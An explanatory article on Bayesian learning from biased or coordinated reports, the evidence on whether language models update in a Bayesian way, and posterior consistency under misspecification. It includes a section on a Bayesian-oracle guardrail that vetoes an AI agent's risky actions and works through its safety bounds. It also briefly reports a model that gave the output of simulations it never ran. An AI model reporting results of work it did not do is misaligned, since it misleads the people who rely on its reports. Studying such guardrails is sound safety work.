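# Bayesian Learners and Systematically Biased Training Data

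## Bayesian learning from other people's reports

Bayesian learning is a way of revising beliefs by the rules of probability. The learner starts with a set of theories, gives each one a probability, and then shifts probability toward the theories that predicted the evidence better. Statisticians use the method to analyse data. Researchers in artificial intelligence also use it as an ideal against which to compare the learners they build.

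Much of anyone's evidence is second-hand. A historian works from chronicles, and a language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to continue text) learns from a large part of the public web. The body of text or other records from which a system learns is its corpus. Most of what a corpus contains on a factual question is reports, which are statements by some source that a claim is true or false. For example, the learner observes only that somebody wrote that a bridge opened in 1932, and must infer from this when the bridge opened. If many sources make the same mistake or tell the same lie, a learner can do all the arithmetic correctly and still become nearly certain of something false.

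### What a report is worth

Call the disputed claim X. The prior is the probability the learner gives X before looking at the evidence, and the posterior is the probability it gives X afterwards. The likelihood is the probability that a theory gives to the evidence the learner actually observed. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds:

posterior odds of X = prior odds of X × (probability of the evidence if X is true ÷ probability of the evidence if X is false)

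The factor in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more probable the evidence is under one theory than under the other.

Suppose each source is right with probability 0.8 and the sources err independently. A report for X then has probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.2 if X is false, so it multiplies the odds of X by 4. A report against X divides the odds by 4. Seven reports for X and three against therefore multiply the odds by 4⁴, or 256. A learner that began at even odds now gives X a probability of 256/257, about 99.6%. Ten reports for X and none against multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, about a million.

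The result still depends on the prior. If the prior probability of X is one in a thousand, the seven-to-three split raises the probability only to about 20%, while the ten unanimous reports raise it to 99.9%.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In base 2, each report for X adds 2 bits to the log-odds and each report against subtracts 2, so seven to three gives 8 bits and ten to none gives 20. Only the margin matters, so seven to three has the same force as four to none or 502 to 498. A thousand sources of this quality should split about 800 to 200, but a learner that fixed the figure of 0.8 in advance cannot take the mismatch into account and still counts 502 to 498 as 8 bits for X.

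### Four kinds of bad data

Random noise in the reports does little lasting harm. Suppose X is true and the sources behave just as the learner assumes. Each report adds 2 bits of evidence for X with probability 0.8 and removes 2 with probability 0.2, an average gain of 1.2 bits. Over n reports the total is about 1.2n bits, with a typical fluctuation of 1.6√n. After ten reports the total is about 12 bits, give or take 5, and after a thousand it is about 1,200, give or take 51. Wrong reports keep arriving, but they matter less and less because the total grows faster than the fluctuation.

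With systematic bias, the errors point the same way across reports. Let X be false but flattering, so that each source, making its own separate mistake, asserts X with probability 0.6. A learner that still assumes a reliability of 0.8 gains 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 bits per report, on average, in favour of the falsehood. A hundred reports bring it to 40 bits, or odds of a trillion to one, and another hundred will make things worse. (Had the learner known that sources assert X with probability 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the same reports would have carried it slowly to the truth, at about 0.15 bits each. The damage comes from bias that the learner's likelihoods leave out.)

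A common source, method or habit can also make several reports wrong together. If ten newspapers reprint one dispatch from an agency that is right with probability 0.8, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in five, and it would be the same with ten thousand newspapers. The correct likelihood ratio for the ten reports together is 4, but a learner that treats them as independent gets about a million. Reports can be only partly dependent, and *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives figures for some of these cases when each report has a reliability of 0.65. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent ones if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and exactly one if it is complete.

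Deliberate falsehood differs from these cases because someone chooses how many false reports to issue. A coordinated campaign promotes a claim X whether or not it is true, so its reports are equally probable either way and should have a likelihood ratio of 1, or zero bits. A learner that mistakes them for ordinary reports counts each as 2 bits of evidence for X. Suppose X is false and a hundred honest sources have lowered the log-odds by the expected 120 bits. Sixty planted reports return the learner to its starting point, and each further one multiplies the odds of X by four. The campaign can cancel the honest reports with 37.5% of the total, well short of a majority. On an obscure question with only three honest reports, four planted ones outweigh them even if all three are right.

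### How far AI systems are Bayesian

The argument that a language model approximates Bayes' rule, though nobody programs it to, starts from how the model is trained. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Summed over a text, this loss is also the length in bits to which the model could compress that text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives this formula, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that the objective of current training methods is maximum compression.

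In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) considered sequences that each come from a source with freshly drawn hidden parameters. In this setting, the predictor that uniquely minimises the training loss, and so compresses best, is a Bayesian that starts with the correct prior over those parameters, updates it after every token, and averages its forecasts over the posterior. In one experiment they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of ones and zeros from a coin whose bias was either 0.2 or 0.8. (These strings have the same statistics as the reports on X when X is false or true.) Knowing that only two biases are possible should save an exact Bayesian 2.290 bits over 256 predictions, compared with one that thinks any bias equally likely. The difference between the corresponding transformers was 2.293 bits.

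The match also held when the learner's assumptions were wrong. Feder and Urbanke tested transformers that had learned one family of sources on sources outside it, where an exact Bayesian that still assumes the original family keeps losing bits however much data it sees. In one test, the theory predicted a permanent loss of 2.237 bits per token, and the transformer lost 2.309.

Large language models train on messier data, and most of the evidence about them concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. The classic account, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), assumes a training corpus in which every document has a hidden concept, such as the pattern of a short biography that runs from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such documents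 well, a model must infer the concept from the opening lines. It makes the same inference when a prompt lists names with nationalities, and it averages the answers under each concept, weighted by the concept's posterior probability. Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples the right concept dominates this average, provided that it is in the training distribution and differs enough from the other concepts.

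In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, for a property of exact Bayesian learners. When the order of the data is irrelevant, such a learner must make the same forecast for the next observation as for a later one, since filling the gap with its own guesses adds no information. After 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more flips, but they failed much more often when they generated 100. Nearly all of them failed on normally distributed numbers. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

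Taken strictly, that conclusion stands. How much the violations cost is a separate matter, and Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, put a price on them in extra code length. Two models from the Qwen2.5 family, after 256 binary observations, paid 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction more than the exact Bayesian would. That is very little. Other work of the period found larger faults, though not always the same ones:

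- Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, traced most of the error to bad priors. Every model they tried began with a lean toward heads. The updates themselves were roughly right, except that the models discounted older flips.
- Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found that seven open models moved in the right direction as flips came in, but small ones often moved too little and large ones often too far.
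- In simulated trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports, weak evidence that followed strong evidence made the probability of conviction drop sharply. Order should make no difference, and instructions to update by Bayes' rule did not cure the fault.

Models can do much better at Bayesian updating when they reason, which means writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented protein classes and laboratory tests, gave the models all the relevant probabilities, and compared their posteriors with the exact ones. Every model did badly without reasoning. By the end, an exact Bayesian choosing its own experiments gave the true class over 30 percentage points more probability than the models did. Recent open models came close to the exact answer when they reasoned.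 On a harder version with no closed-form solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run. Once it could execute code, it ran them and matched the Bayesian reference.

The newest models may not need much help on simple cases. Shao and colleagues showed four of them six reports on a yes-or-no question, stated how reliable each report was, and told the models to count each source only once. When the reports are independent, following this instruction produces answers at a mean squared distance of 0.0441 from the exact posterior, a figure that can be calculated beforehand. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 test cases, and their distance from the posterior grew by 0.0440 and 0.0441 respectively, so their answers without the instruction must have been almost exactly Bayesian. The smaller GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 cases and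 its answers still moved closer to the posterior, so its unaided answers had been noticeably less accurate.

A strong current model can do the calculation in the running example. But in Filbry's protein tests and Shao's, the model received the likelihoods. Nobody supplies the figure of 0.8 for a web page, and the result is only as accurate as that figure.

Updating on a prompt also differs from absorbing a corpus, which is where most of a model's factual beliefs come from. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that good Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks does not make training itself a Bayesian update over network weights. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) treats training as an approximate search for the shortest program that generates the data, much like an ideal Bayesian that treats every computer program as a theory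 and favours the short ones. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that low loss alone does not establish this, and that the argument needs further assumptions about how well the programs it constructs represent all the others. The objection looks right. "Approximately Bayesian" is a useful idealisation of a trained model's beliefs about the world and has some evidence behind it, but the evidence is much better for what happens inside a prompt.

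### What people write and what is true

The earlier learner, with seven reports for X and three against, assigns a probability of 0.996 to X being true but only 0.798 to the next report favouring X, because one source in five gets it wrong even if X is true. Next-word training scores a model only on the second probability. In this example the learner computes the second from the first, so a good predictor of text may well contain an estimate of the truth. But the loss does not require the model to state that estimate when asked.

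On a biased corpus, a claim can be probably false even though a document that mentions it will probably assert it. Suppose X is false and 90% of the documents that mention it assert it. A model that gives the assertion a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.47 bits per document, the lowest possible without further clues from the context. A model that gives it 0.1, because X is false, has an average loss of about 3 bits. Training therefore pushes the weights toward the first model, and a perfect predictor of the corpus reproduces its bias in full. Krestnikov, who trained models on deliberately falsified corpora, writes in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) that "models compress text, not reality." Developers train their models further after this stage, often on people's ratings of answers, but ratings are also reports, and raters can share a misconception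 as easily as authors can.

Some researchers try to obtain a posterior directly instead of hoping that prediction will produce one. *Position* (2026), which argues for Bayesian consistency in the systems that coordinate AI agents, cites a transformer by Reuter and colleagues that, for certain standard statistical models, outputs posteriors nearly as good as those of the best sampling methods. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had learned to recommend flights by copying an ideal Bayesian's recommendations, including the mistaken ones. It agreed with the Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a counterpart trained on the users' true choices. Both methods require someone to specify the likelihoods, and neither provides a way to determine them for human testimony. In *Superintelligent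 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a Scientist AI that would address this harder problem, because it would have to explain why people write what they write, whereas a language model only has to imitate them.

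## How evidence eliminates false theories

When independent sources are right with probability 0.8, each report adds an average of 1.2 bits to the log-odds of the truth. This figure is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log likelihood ratio per observation in favor of the true theory over a rival. It determines how fast evidence eliminates the rival.

### The rate of elimination

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and a learner compares this true theory with one rival, that the coin is fair. A head is 1.4 times as probable under the true theory (0.7 ÷ 0.5), and a tail is 0.6 times as probable (0.3 ÷ 0.5). In natural logarithms, a head adds 0.336 to the log-odds of the truth and a tail subtracts 0.511. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Since 70% of tosses are heads, the average gain per toss is

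0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 ≈ 0.082 nats

After 100 tosses with the expected 70 heads, the total is 8.23 nats, so a learner that began at even odds favours the true theory by about 3,700 to 1. Luck still matters after 100 tosses. With 65 heads the odds would be only 54 to 1, and with 75 they would be 259,000 to 1. With 60 heads or fewer, which happens about 2% of the time, the fair-coin theory is ahead. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that the fair-coin theory is ahead is below one in a billion.

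For a true distribution P and a rival Q, the general formula is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

where the sum runs over every possible observation x. After n independent observations, the expected log-odds of the truth against the rival are the prior log-odds plus n × KL(P‖Q).

This rate is never negative. Each observation x multiplies the rival's odds by Q(x) ÷ P(x). If P is true, the expected value of this factor is Σ P(x) × Q(x) ÷ P(x) = Σ Q(x) = 1, so the rival's odds do not change in expectation. But the expected logarithm of a varying quantity is lower than the logarithm of its expected value, which here is log 1 = 0, so the rival's log-odds fall on average. Both results hold because the rival's odds rise enormously in a few improbable sequences of tosses and fall in nearly all the others.

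The closer the rival's predictions are to the truth, the longer elimination takes. Against a rival bias of 0.69 the rate is only 0.00024 nats per toss, and the learner needs about 35,000 tosses to reach 3,700 to 1. If two theories make exactly the same predictions, the rate is zero and the odds stay at their prior value forever. At the other extreme, the theory that the coin has two heads is finished at the first tail, because it gives tails a probability of zero and its divergence from the truth is infinite. (The divergence is not symmetric. If the coin really does have two heads, the fair-coin theory loses only 0.69 nats per toss.)

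The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes Bayesian reasoning as a form of induction by elimination, in which a low prior for the true hypothesis only slows the elimination of its rivals. In the coin example, overcoming prior odds of a million to one against the true hypothesis takes 13.8 nats of evidence, or about 168 extra tosses.

Priors matter more against theories that somebody makes up after seeing the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone can construct a hypothesis that entails all the evidence so far, and likelihoods cannot rule it out. One such hypothesis for the coin is that the 100 tosses had to come out in exactly the order they did. It gives the data a probability of 1, while the true theory gives them about e⁻⁶¹. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible orders, and a learner with no reason to favour any of them in advance has to divide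 its prior among 2¹⁰⁰ such hypotheses. If together they have the same prior as the true theory, the true theory ends up favoured over the one that fits by 3,700 to 1. The fair-coin theory loses by the same margin, because equal weights on all possible orders amount to a fair coin.

### When the posterior converges on the truth

With infinitely many rivals, the posterior may not settle on the true theory even if the evidence eventually favours that theory over each rival, because at any given time some rivals will fit the data well by chance. Statisticians call a posterior consistent at a true theory θ₀ if it eventually concentrates as close to θ₀ as one likes. In symbols, Π(U | X₁, …, Xₙ) → 1 as n grows, where Π is the learner's probability and U is any neighbourhood of θ₀ (all the theories within some small distance of it).

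Joseph Doob proved the first general theorem on when a Bayesian learner converges to the truth in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) lists its assumptions. Apart from technical conditions, they are that the observations are independent draws from a single distribution, that different theories imply different distributions, and that the truth is itself a random draw from the learner's prior. Under these assumptions, the posterior concentrates on the true theory with probability 1 as observations accumulate. The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian's current probability for a claim equals the expected value of its later probability. Probabilities with this property must converge. They converge to the truth because endless data reveal the frequency of every outcome, and only one theory matches all of those frequencies.

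Doob's theorem covers a set of truths with prior probability 1, so it allows the learner to fail on a set with prior probability zero. A learner that puts its whole prior on one theory satisfies the theorem but is wrong if any other theory is true. Miller replies that a sensible prior leaves very little room for failure. If the theories have finitely many parameters and the prior spreads over all their values, the exceptions have zero volume in parameter space. But Miller concedes that the theorem cannot be used to tell whether any particular truth is an exception.

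Lorraine Schwartz's theorem of 1965 does give a guarantee for a particular truth P₀. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, states its two conditions for independent data:

- For the neighbourhood U in question, there are statistical tests that distinguish P₀ from everything outside U, with error rates that go to zero as the data grow.
- The prior gives positive probability to theories arbitrarily close to P₀ in KL divergence: Π(P : KL(P₀‖P) < δ) > 0 for every δ > 0.

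The second condition fits the coin example. A theory within δ of the truth loses at most δ nats per observation on average, so a group of such theories with any positive prior probability will eventually overtake rivals that lose faster. The tests prevent infinitely many rivals from collectively matching that group by chance. According to *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019), many modern consistency results build on this theorem. The theorem's KL condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Kleijn gives an example in which no prior can meet it but the posterior is still consistent.

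*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) examines how badly learning can fail without such a condition. With a coin or a die, the learner converges on the true probabilities as long as its prior does not exclude them. With infinitely many possible outcomes, that may not be enough. In an example Freedman published in 1963, the data are whole numbers from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, and the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that distribution. The posterior nevertheless converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

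A construction from Freedman's 1965 paper, which Kleijn also explains, shows how a Bayesian learner can settle on a false theory even when its prior includes theories very close to the truth. Half of the prior goes to one false theory that gives every whole number some probability. The other half covers theories that each give zero probability to at least one number. Some of these are extremely close to the truth in the ordinary sense, since they may match it almost perfectly and rule out only some very large number. But the true distribution eventually produces every number, and when a number appears that a theory rules out, that theory's probability drops to zero. For a suitable choice of prior, this eliminates everything near the truth and leaves the false theory. Schwartz's condition does not hold here because each of the nearby theories is infinitely far from the truth in KL divergence.

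Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians tended to respond that "nobody would ever use a prior like that." So they also looked at priors that working Bayesians had suggested. One was for estimating a quantity from measurements whose errors have an unknown but symmetric distribution. For some error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate never converges to the right value, although the mean and median of the measurements do. With a large sample, the Bayesian estimate is off by a fixed amount, and is about equally likely to be too high or too low.

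None of this can happen to a learner who has a finite or infinite list of theories and gives the true one a positive prior. The exceptions in Doob's theorem have a total prior probability of zero, so a theory with a positive prior cannot be one of them.

### A guardrail built on elimination

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from that last case. Its goal is a guardrail, a procedure that vetoes an AI agent's proposed action if it is too likely to cause harm. The true probability of harm depends on the true theory, which nobody knows. The paper compares the situation to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, one of whom is right. A majority vote may go against the right member, but the highest estimate of harm on the committee can never be lower than the right member's estimate, so a guardrail that uses the highest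 estimate is safe. The remaining problem is deciding which theories are plausible enough to include.

For independent data, the relevant result is true theory dominance (Proposition 3.1). If the theories are distinct and the true theory has a positive prior, then with probability 1 its posterior tends to 1, and from some point onward no other theory has a higher posterior. After that point, the guardrail can select the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm, and use that theory's estimate. If the selected theory is false, its posterior is no higher than the true theory's, so it must predict at least as high a probability of harm. However, the proposition does not specify when that point comes, and the learner cannot observe whether it has passed.

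An agent's data are rarely independent anyway, because what it learns affects what it does and therefore what it sees next. Without independence the truth may never come to dominate, but Proposition 4.2 limits how far it can fall:

Probability that the truth's posterior ever drops below δ × its prior ≤ δ

For example, if the truth has a prior of one in a thousand and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below one in 20,000.

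The proof uses the fact that when a theory is true, a rival's odds relative to it do not rise in expectation. One divided by the true theory's posterior equals 1 plus the total odds of its rivals, so this quantity does not rise in expectation either. By an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, a positive quantity that does not rise in expectation has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to a share price. If nobody can expect to profit from holding the share, the chance that its price ever grows twentyfold is at most one in twenty.

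The bound cannot be improved much in general. Suppose the true theory gives a particular first observation a probability of δ, a rival theory gives it a probability of 1, and both give the same probabilities to everything afterwards. That observation occurs with probability δ. If it does, the true theory's odds relative to the rival are multiplied by δ, and no later evidence restores them.

Since the truth probably never falls below a known level, the committee can consist of every theory above that level. The actual rule is slightly more lenient. The learner ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If five theories have posteriors of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01 and α is 0.1, the first three stay. The fourth would need 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, slightly less than the 0.1 that a plain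 cutoff at α would require. By Proposition 4.4, if α is less than δ times the truth's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth is on the committee at every moment. It follows, as Proposition 4.5, that with the same probability the true risk of any action is never higher than the largest estimate from any theory on the committee.

This can be much more cautious than averaging over the posterior. Suppose the third theory gives an action a 30% chance of causing harm and the other four give it 1%. The posterior average is about 5%, but the guardrail uses 30%.

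### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem, a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has, but a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's payout is the number of its paying features plus random noise, so the agent learns something about the other arms from every pull. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely.

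The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so the arms that pay best are also the most dangerous. This imitates a user whose profits conflict with safety. Each guardrail forbids a pull if its estimate of the risk is above a limit C. An episode ends when the machine explodes, when the guardrail forbids all ten arms, or after 25 pulls. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for various values of C and α.

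With α near 1, the committee shrank to the leading theory or little more, so the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. Raising α still increased the agent's reward up to a point, but with C at 0.1 and a high α, early deaths began to reduce the reward too. With α near 0, the committee was so large that at least one theory in it rated the risk of almost every pull as too high, and both deaths and rewards were low. The guardrail from the theorem for independent data was about as cautious, even though the theorem's assumptions do not hold in the simulation.

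With a guardrail that knew the hidden list, the agent almost never died when C was small, but it often died when C was 0.1. That is unsurprising, since 25 pulls with a 10% risk each would kill it 93% of the time.

The experiment also tested a guardrail that averages the risk over the posterior. This guardrail had no deaths when C was small, and for intermediate values of α the committee did about as well, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the committee to the average. However, the test favoured averaging, because the simulation drew the hidden list from exactly the agent's prior, which made the average risk correct over many episodes. The committee's guarantee does not require the list to be drawn this way.

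That guarantee requires a very small α. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee at all. In a separate run without deaths or vetoes, committees with larger α still gave estimates at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for fairly safe actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a committee with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

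### What the conditions mean for human text

The guarantees hold only if the learner's prior gives the true theory a nonzero probability and the true theory generated the data. The bandit simulation was built to meet both conditions. With human text, each condition is considerably harder to meet than it seems.

The theory that a bridge opened in 1932 does not give a probability to any sentence until the learner adds an account of who writes about bridges, how often they get dates wrong and whom they copy. The learner must therefore give a nonzero prior to the theory and this account together. This condition, called realizability, requires the process that produced the data, including reporting errors, to be among the theories with nonzero prior. The theorems do not apply without it. For example, if a coin is fair but the learner considers only 0.7 and 0.3 as probabilities of heads, it will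 alternate between favoring one and the other forever.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests allowing every computer program as a theory, with a prior of about 2⁻ᴸ for a theory that takes L bits to describe. This should include any explanation that a human could conceive, but complicated explanations start with much lower probabilities. In the earlier example of a flattering falsehood, each report favours the true account over the simple theory that the claim is true and sources are 80% reliable, but only by about 0.15 bits. If the account of why people flatter themselves takes 1,000 extra bits to describe, the learner needs about 6,600 reports to overcome its lower prior. Few factual questions have that many, although the learner can combine reports from all the questions on which people show the same habit.

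A small prior also weakens the guardrail. If the true theory has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, α must be even smaller, and the committee may then include theories that predict disaster from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among their open problems. Another is that a real system can only approximate the posterior. Bengio considers the approximation most dangerous when it leaves out a plausible theory altogether, because the system may then be confidently wrong about harm.

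Whether the true theory generated the data depends on what the theories describe. If they describe how text comes to be written, a corpus full of shared mistakes still comes from the true theory, because that theory includes the mistakes. Proposition 4.2 also allows for authors who copy one another, provided the true theory gives the copying its correct probability. But if the theories describe only the world, and the learner treats every sentence as an observation of it, a biased corpus comes from none of them. Tampering with records of harm, an example Bengio and colleagues discuss, can cause a similar failure.

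In his post, Bengio sets such cases aside by assuming that the data are "genuine and not consistently erroneous," and acknowledges that otherwise the posterior could be completely wrong. He also predicts that a Bayesian AI would discard the conspiracy theories that fill much of the internet, because they are incompatible with the data. That is right if the data include enough observations that contradict them. But if the corpus consists mostly of believers' writing and the learner treats their claims as true, the conspiracy theory fits the data well and the learner eliminates the true theory instead.

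## What happens when the learner's assumptions about its data are wrong

Statisticians call a learner's model misspecified when realizability fails, meaning that no theory the learner considers describes how its data arose. The learner can still apply Bayes' rule, and its posterior usually still converges.

### The least wrong theory wins

Let P be the true distribution of the data, and let A and B be two theories, both false. An observation x adds ln(A(x) ÷ B(x)) to the log-odds of A against B. On average, over data from P, the gain per observation is

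KL(P‖B) − KL(P‖A)

Of any two theories, the one with the smaller KL divergence from the truth becomes overwhelmingly more probable as the data accumulate. If the truth is not among the theories the learner considers, the learner becomes as sure of the least wrong one as it would have been of the truth.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved the first general result about learners whose assumptions are wrong. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a limited set of theories, which later work identifies as those closest to the truth in KL divergence. If the set contains more than one theory, the posterior may not converge, as with the learner that alternates forever between biases of 0.7 and 0.3 for a fair coin. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single theory.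 *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters. The extension requires the prior to put enough probability near the closest theory, and it limits how complex the set of theories may be.

Bengio and colleagues note that their theorem on true theory dominance can be adapted in the same way. If the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories that diverge least from it. A guardrail built on that posterior would limit the harm those theories predict, which may be very different from the real risk.

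Suppose claim X is false. A fraction f of sources assert X no matter what. The others are honest and are right with probability 0.8. The learner draws each report from a randomly chosen source and treats every source as independent and 80% reliable.

A report favours X with probability f + 0.2(1 − f), or 0.2 + 0.8f. Since the learner adds 2 bits for each report in favour and subtracts 2 for each report against, the log-odds of X change by an average of

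3.2f − 1.2 bits per report

The average gain per report in favour of X is negative when f is small, so a modest number of liars only slows the learner down. The gain reaches zero at f = 37.5%, where planted reports cancelled the honest ones in the earlier campaign example. Above that, the learner converges on the falsehood. At f = 40%, 52% of the reports favour X and the average gain is 0.08 bits. A thousand reports add 80 bits on average, which gives odds of roughly 10²⁴ to 1 in favour of X, even though it is false. The typical fluctuation at that point is 63 bits, so there is still about a one in ten chance that X is not ahead. After 10,000 reports that chance is below one in ten thousand.

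The theory that X is true predicts that 80% of reports will be in favour, and the theory that X is false predicts 20%. The actual rate is 52%, which gives a divergence of 0.283 bits per report for the first theory and 0.363 for the second. The difference is the 0.08 bits above. Both theories fit the data very badly, since each gives the split of 520 to 480 a probability below 2⁻²⁸⁰, but the data affect the posterior only through the ratio of the two probabilities.

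As with the flattering falsehood, a learner with the right likelihoods would reach the truth from the same reports. One whose likelihoods account for the 40% of sources that always assert X would get an average of 565 bits of evidence *against* X from the thousand reports.

The threshold of 37.5% depends on how reliable the honest sources are. If they are right with probability r, the learner goes wrong once f exceeds 1 − 1/(2r). This threshold is one half for perfect sources and one sixth for sources that are right 60% of the time. As long as the learner assumes that every source is equally reliable and better than chance, the reliability it assumes affects only how confident it becomes, not the threshold.

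At exactly 37.5%, the evidence is balanced on average, but the learner usually still becomes confident in one side. Each report moves the log-odds up or down by 2 bits, and after 1,000 reports there is an 87% chance that the learner gives one side or the other odds of at least 4,096 to 1. The side it favors is as likely to be false as true.

### Certainty around the wrong value

When the answer to a question is a number, the learner reports an interval as well as a best estimate. Suppose a bridge is 1,000 metres long. Reports of its length have a standard deviation of 50 metres and are 10 metres too high on average, perhaps because people exaggerate. The learner knows the standard deviation but doesn't know about the bias, and it has no strong prior.

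After 10 reports, the learner's 95% interval extends 31 metres on either side of its estimate. It contains the true length about 90% of the time, so the bias has done little harm. After 100 reports, the interval extends about 10 metres each way and contains the true length only 48% of the time. After 1,000, it extends 3 metres each way around an estimate near 1,010, and the chance that it contains the true length is below one in 100,000. On average, the estimate has hardly moved since the first report, and only the stated uncertainty has changed.

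Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that for smooth models with finitely many parameters, the posterior approaches an increasingly narrow normal distribution around the parameter value that brings the model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. This is much like its behaviour around the true value when the model is right. However, the posterior's width comes from the learner's model, so it may not match how much the estimate actually varies from one sample to the next. In their example, the learner assumes that measurements have a variance of 1 when they don't. The posterior is still centred correctly, but if the true standard deviation is 2, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time, however large the sample.

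More data reduces the influence of a bad prior but generally cannot correct a bad likelihood, as Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. The KL-closest theory can also be a poor choice in practice, because the penalty for an observation grows without limit as the probability the theory gives it approaches zero. If one report in a hundred adds a zero to the length of a 1,000-metre bridge, and the others are right on average, the closest normal distribution has its centre at 1,090 metres. Some of the remedies that Jewson reviews, such as tempered and coarsened posteriors, deliberately give the data less weight.

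Some wrong assumptions do no damage. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 paper shows that a Bayesian who fits a curve to data and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve. The damage depends on whether the false assumption bears on the question being asked. A mistake about the shape of the noise may not affect the estimated curve, but an unrecognised tendency in the data to assert X directly affects what the learner concludes about X.

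### True statements in a misleading sample

A corpus can mislead a learner even if every statement in it is true. For example, an archive might record every plane crash accurately but hardly any safe landings. A learner that treats the archive as a random sample of flights will conclude that flying is far more dangerous than it is. The mistake is again in the learner's likelihood, which doesn't account for crashes being more likely to be recorded than safe landings.

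Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error. Take a population of N people, n of whom are in the sample, and some quantity whose average over the population we want to know. Then

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's value and whether that person is in the sample. The formula follows from the definitions. The gap between the sample and population averages equals the covariance between value and inclusion, divided by the sampled fraction n/N, and writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives the three factors. The formula therefore holds for any sample, however it came about, provided that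 the recorded values are truthful.

In a simple random sample, ρ is typically about 1/√N, which for a large country is tiny. Nothing keeps it that small when people select themselves. To show how much a slightly larger ρ costs, Meng asks how big a simple random sample would have to be to do equally well on average. This effective sample size is about

(n ÷ (N − n)) ÷ ρ²

With ρ = 0.05, which most researchers would consider negligible, a sample of half the population is no more informative than a random sample of 400 people. Half the eligible voters in the United States in 2016 was about 115 million people.

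Meng's main example of what he calls the Big Data Paradox ("the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves") is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey of voters, he estimated a correlation ρ of about −0.005 between responding to a survey and planning to vote for Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, had answered, this correlation would have cut the effective sample size to around 400. In an evenly split race, it would arise if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answered. That difference would shift the estimate by 2.5 percentage points, some 76 times the conventional standard error, which is about 0.03 points for 2.3 million answers.

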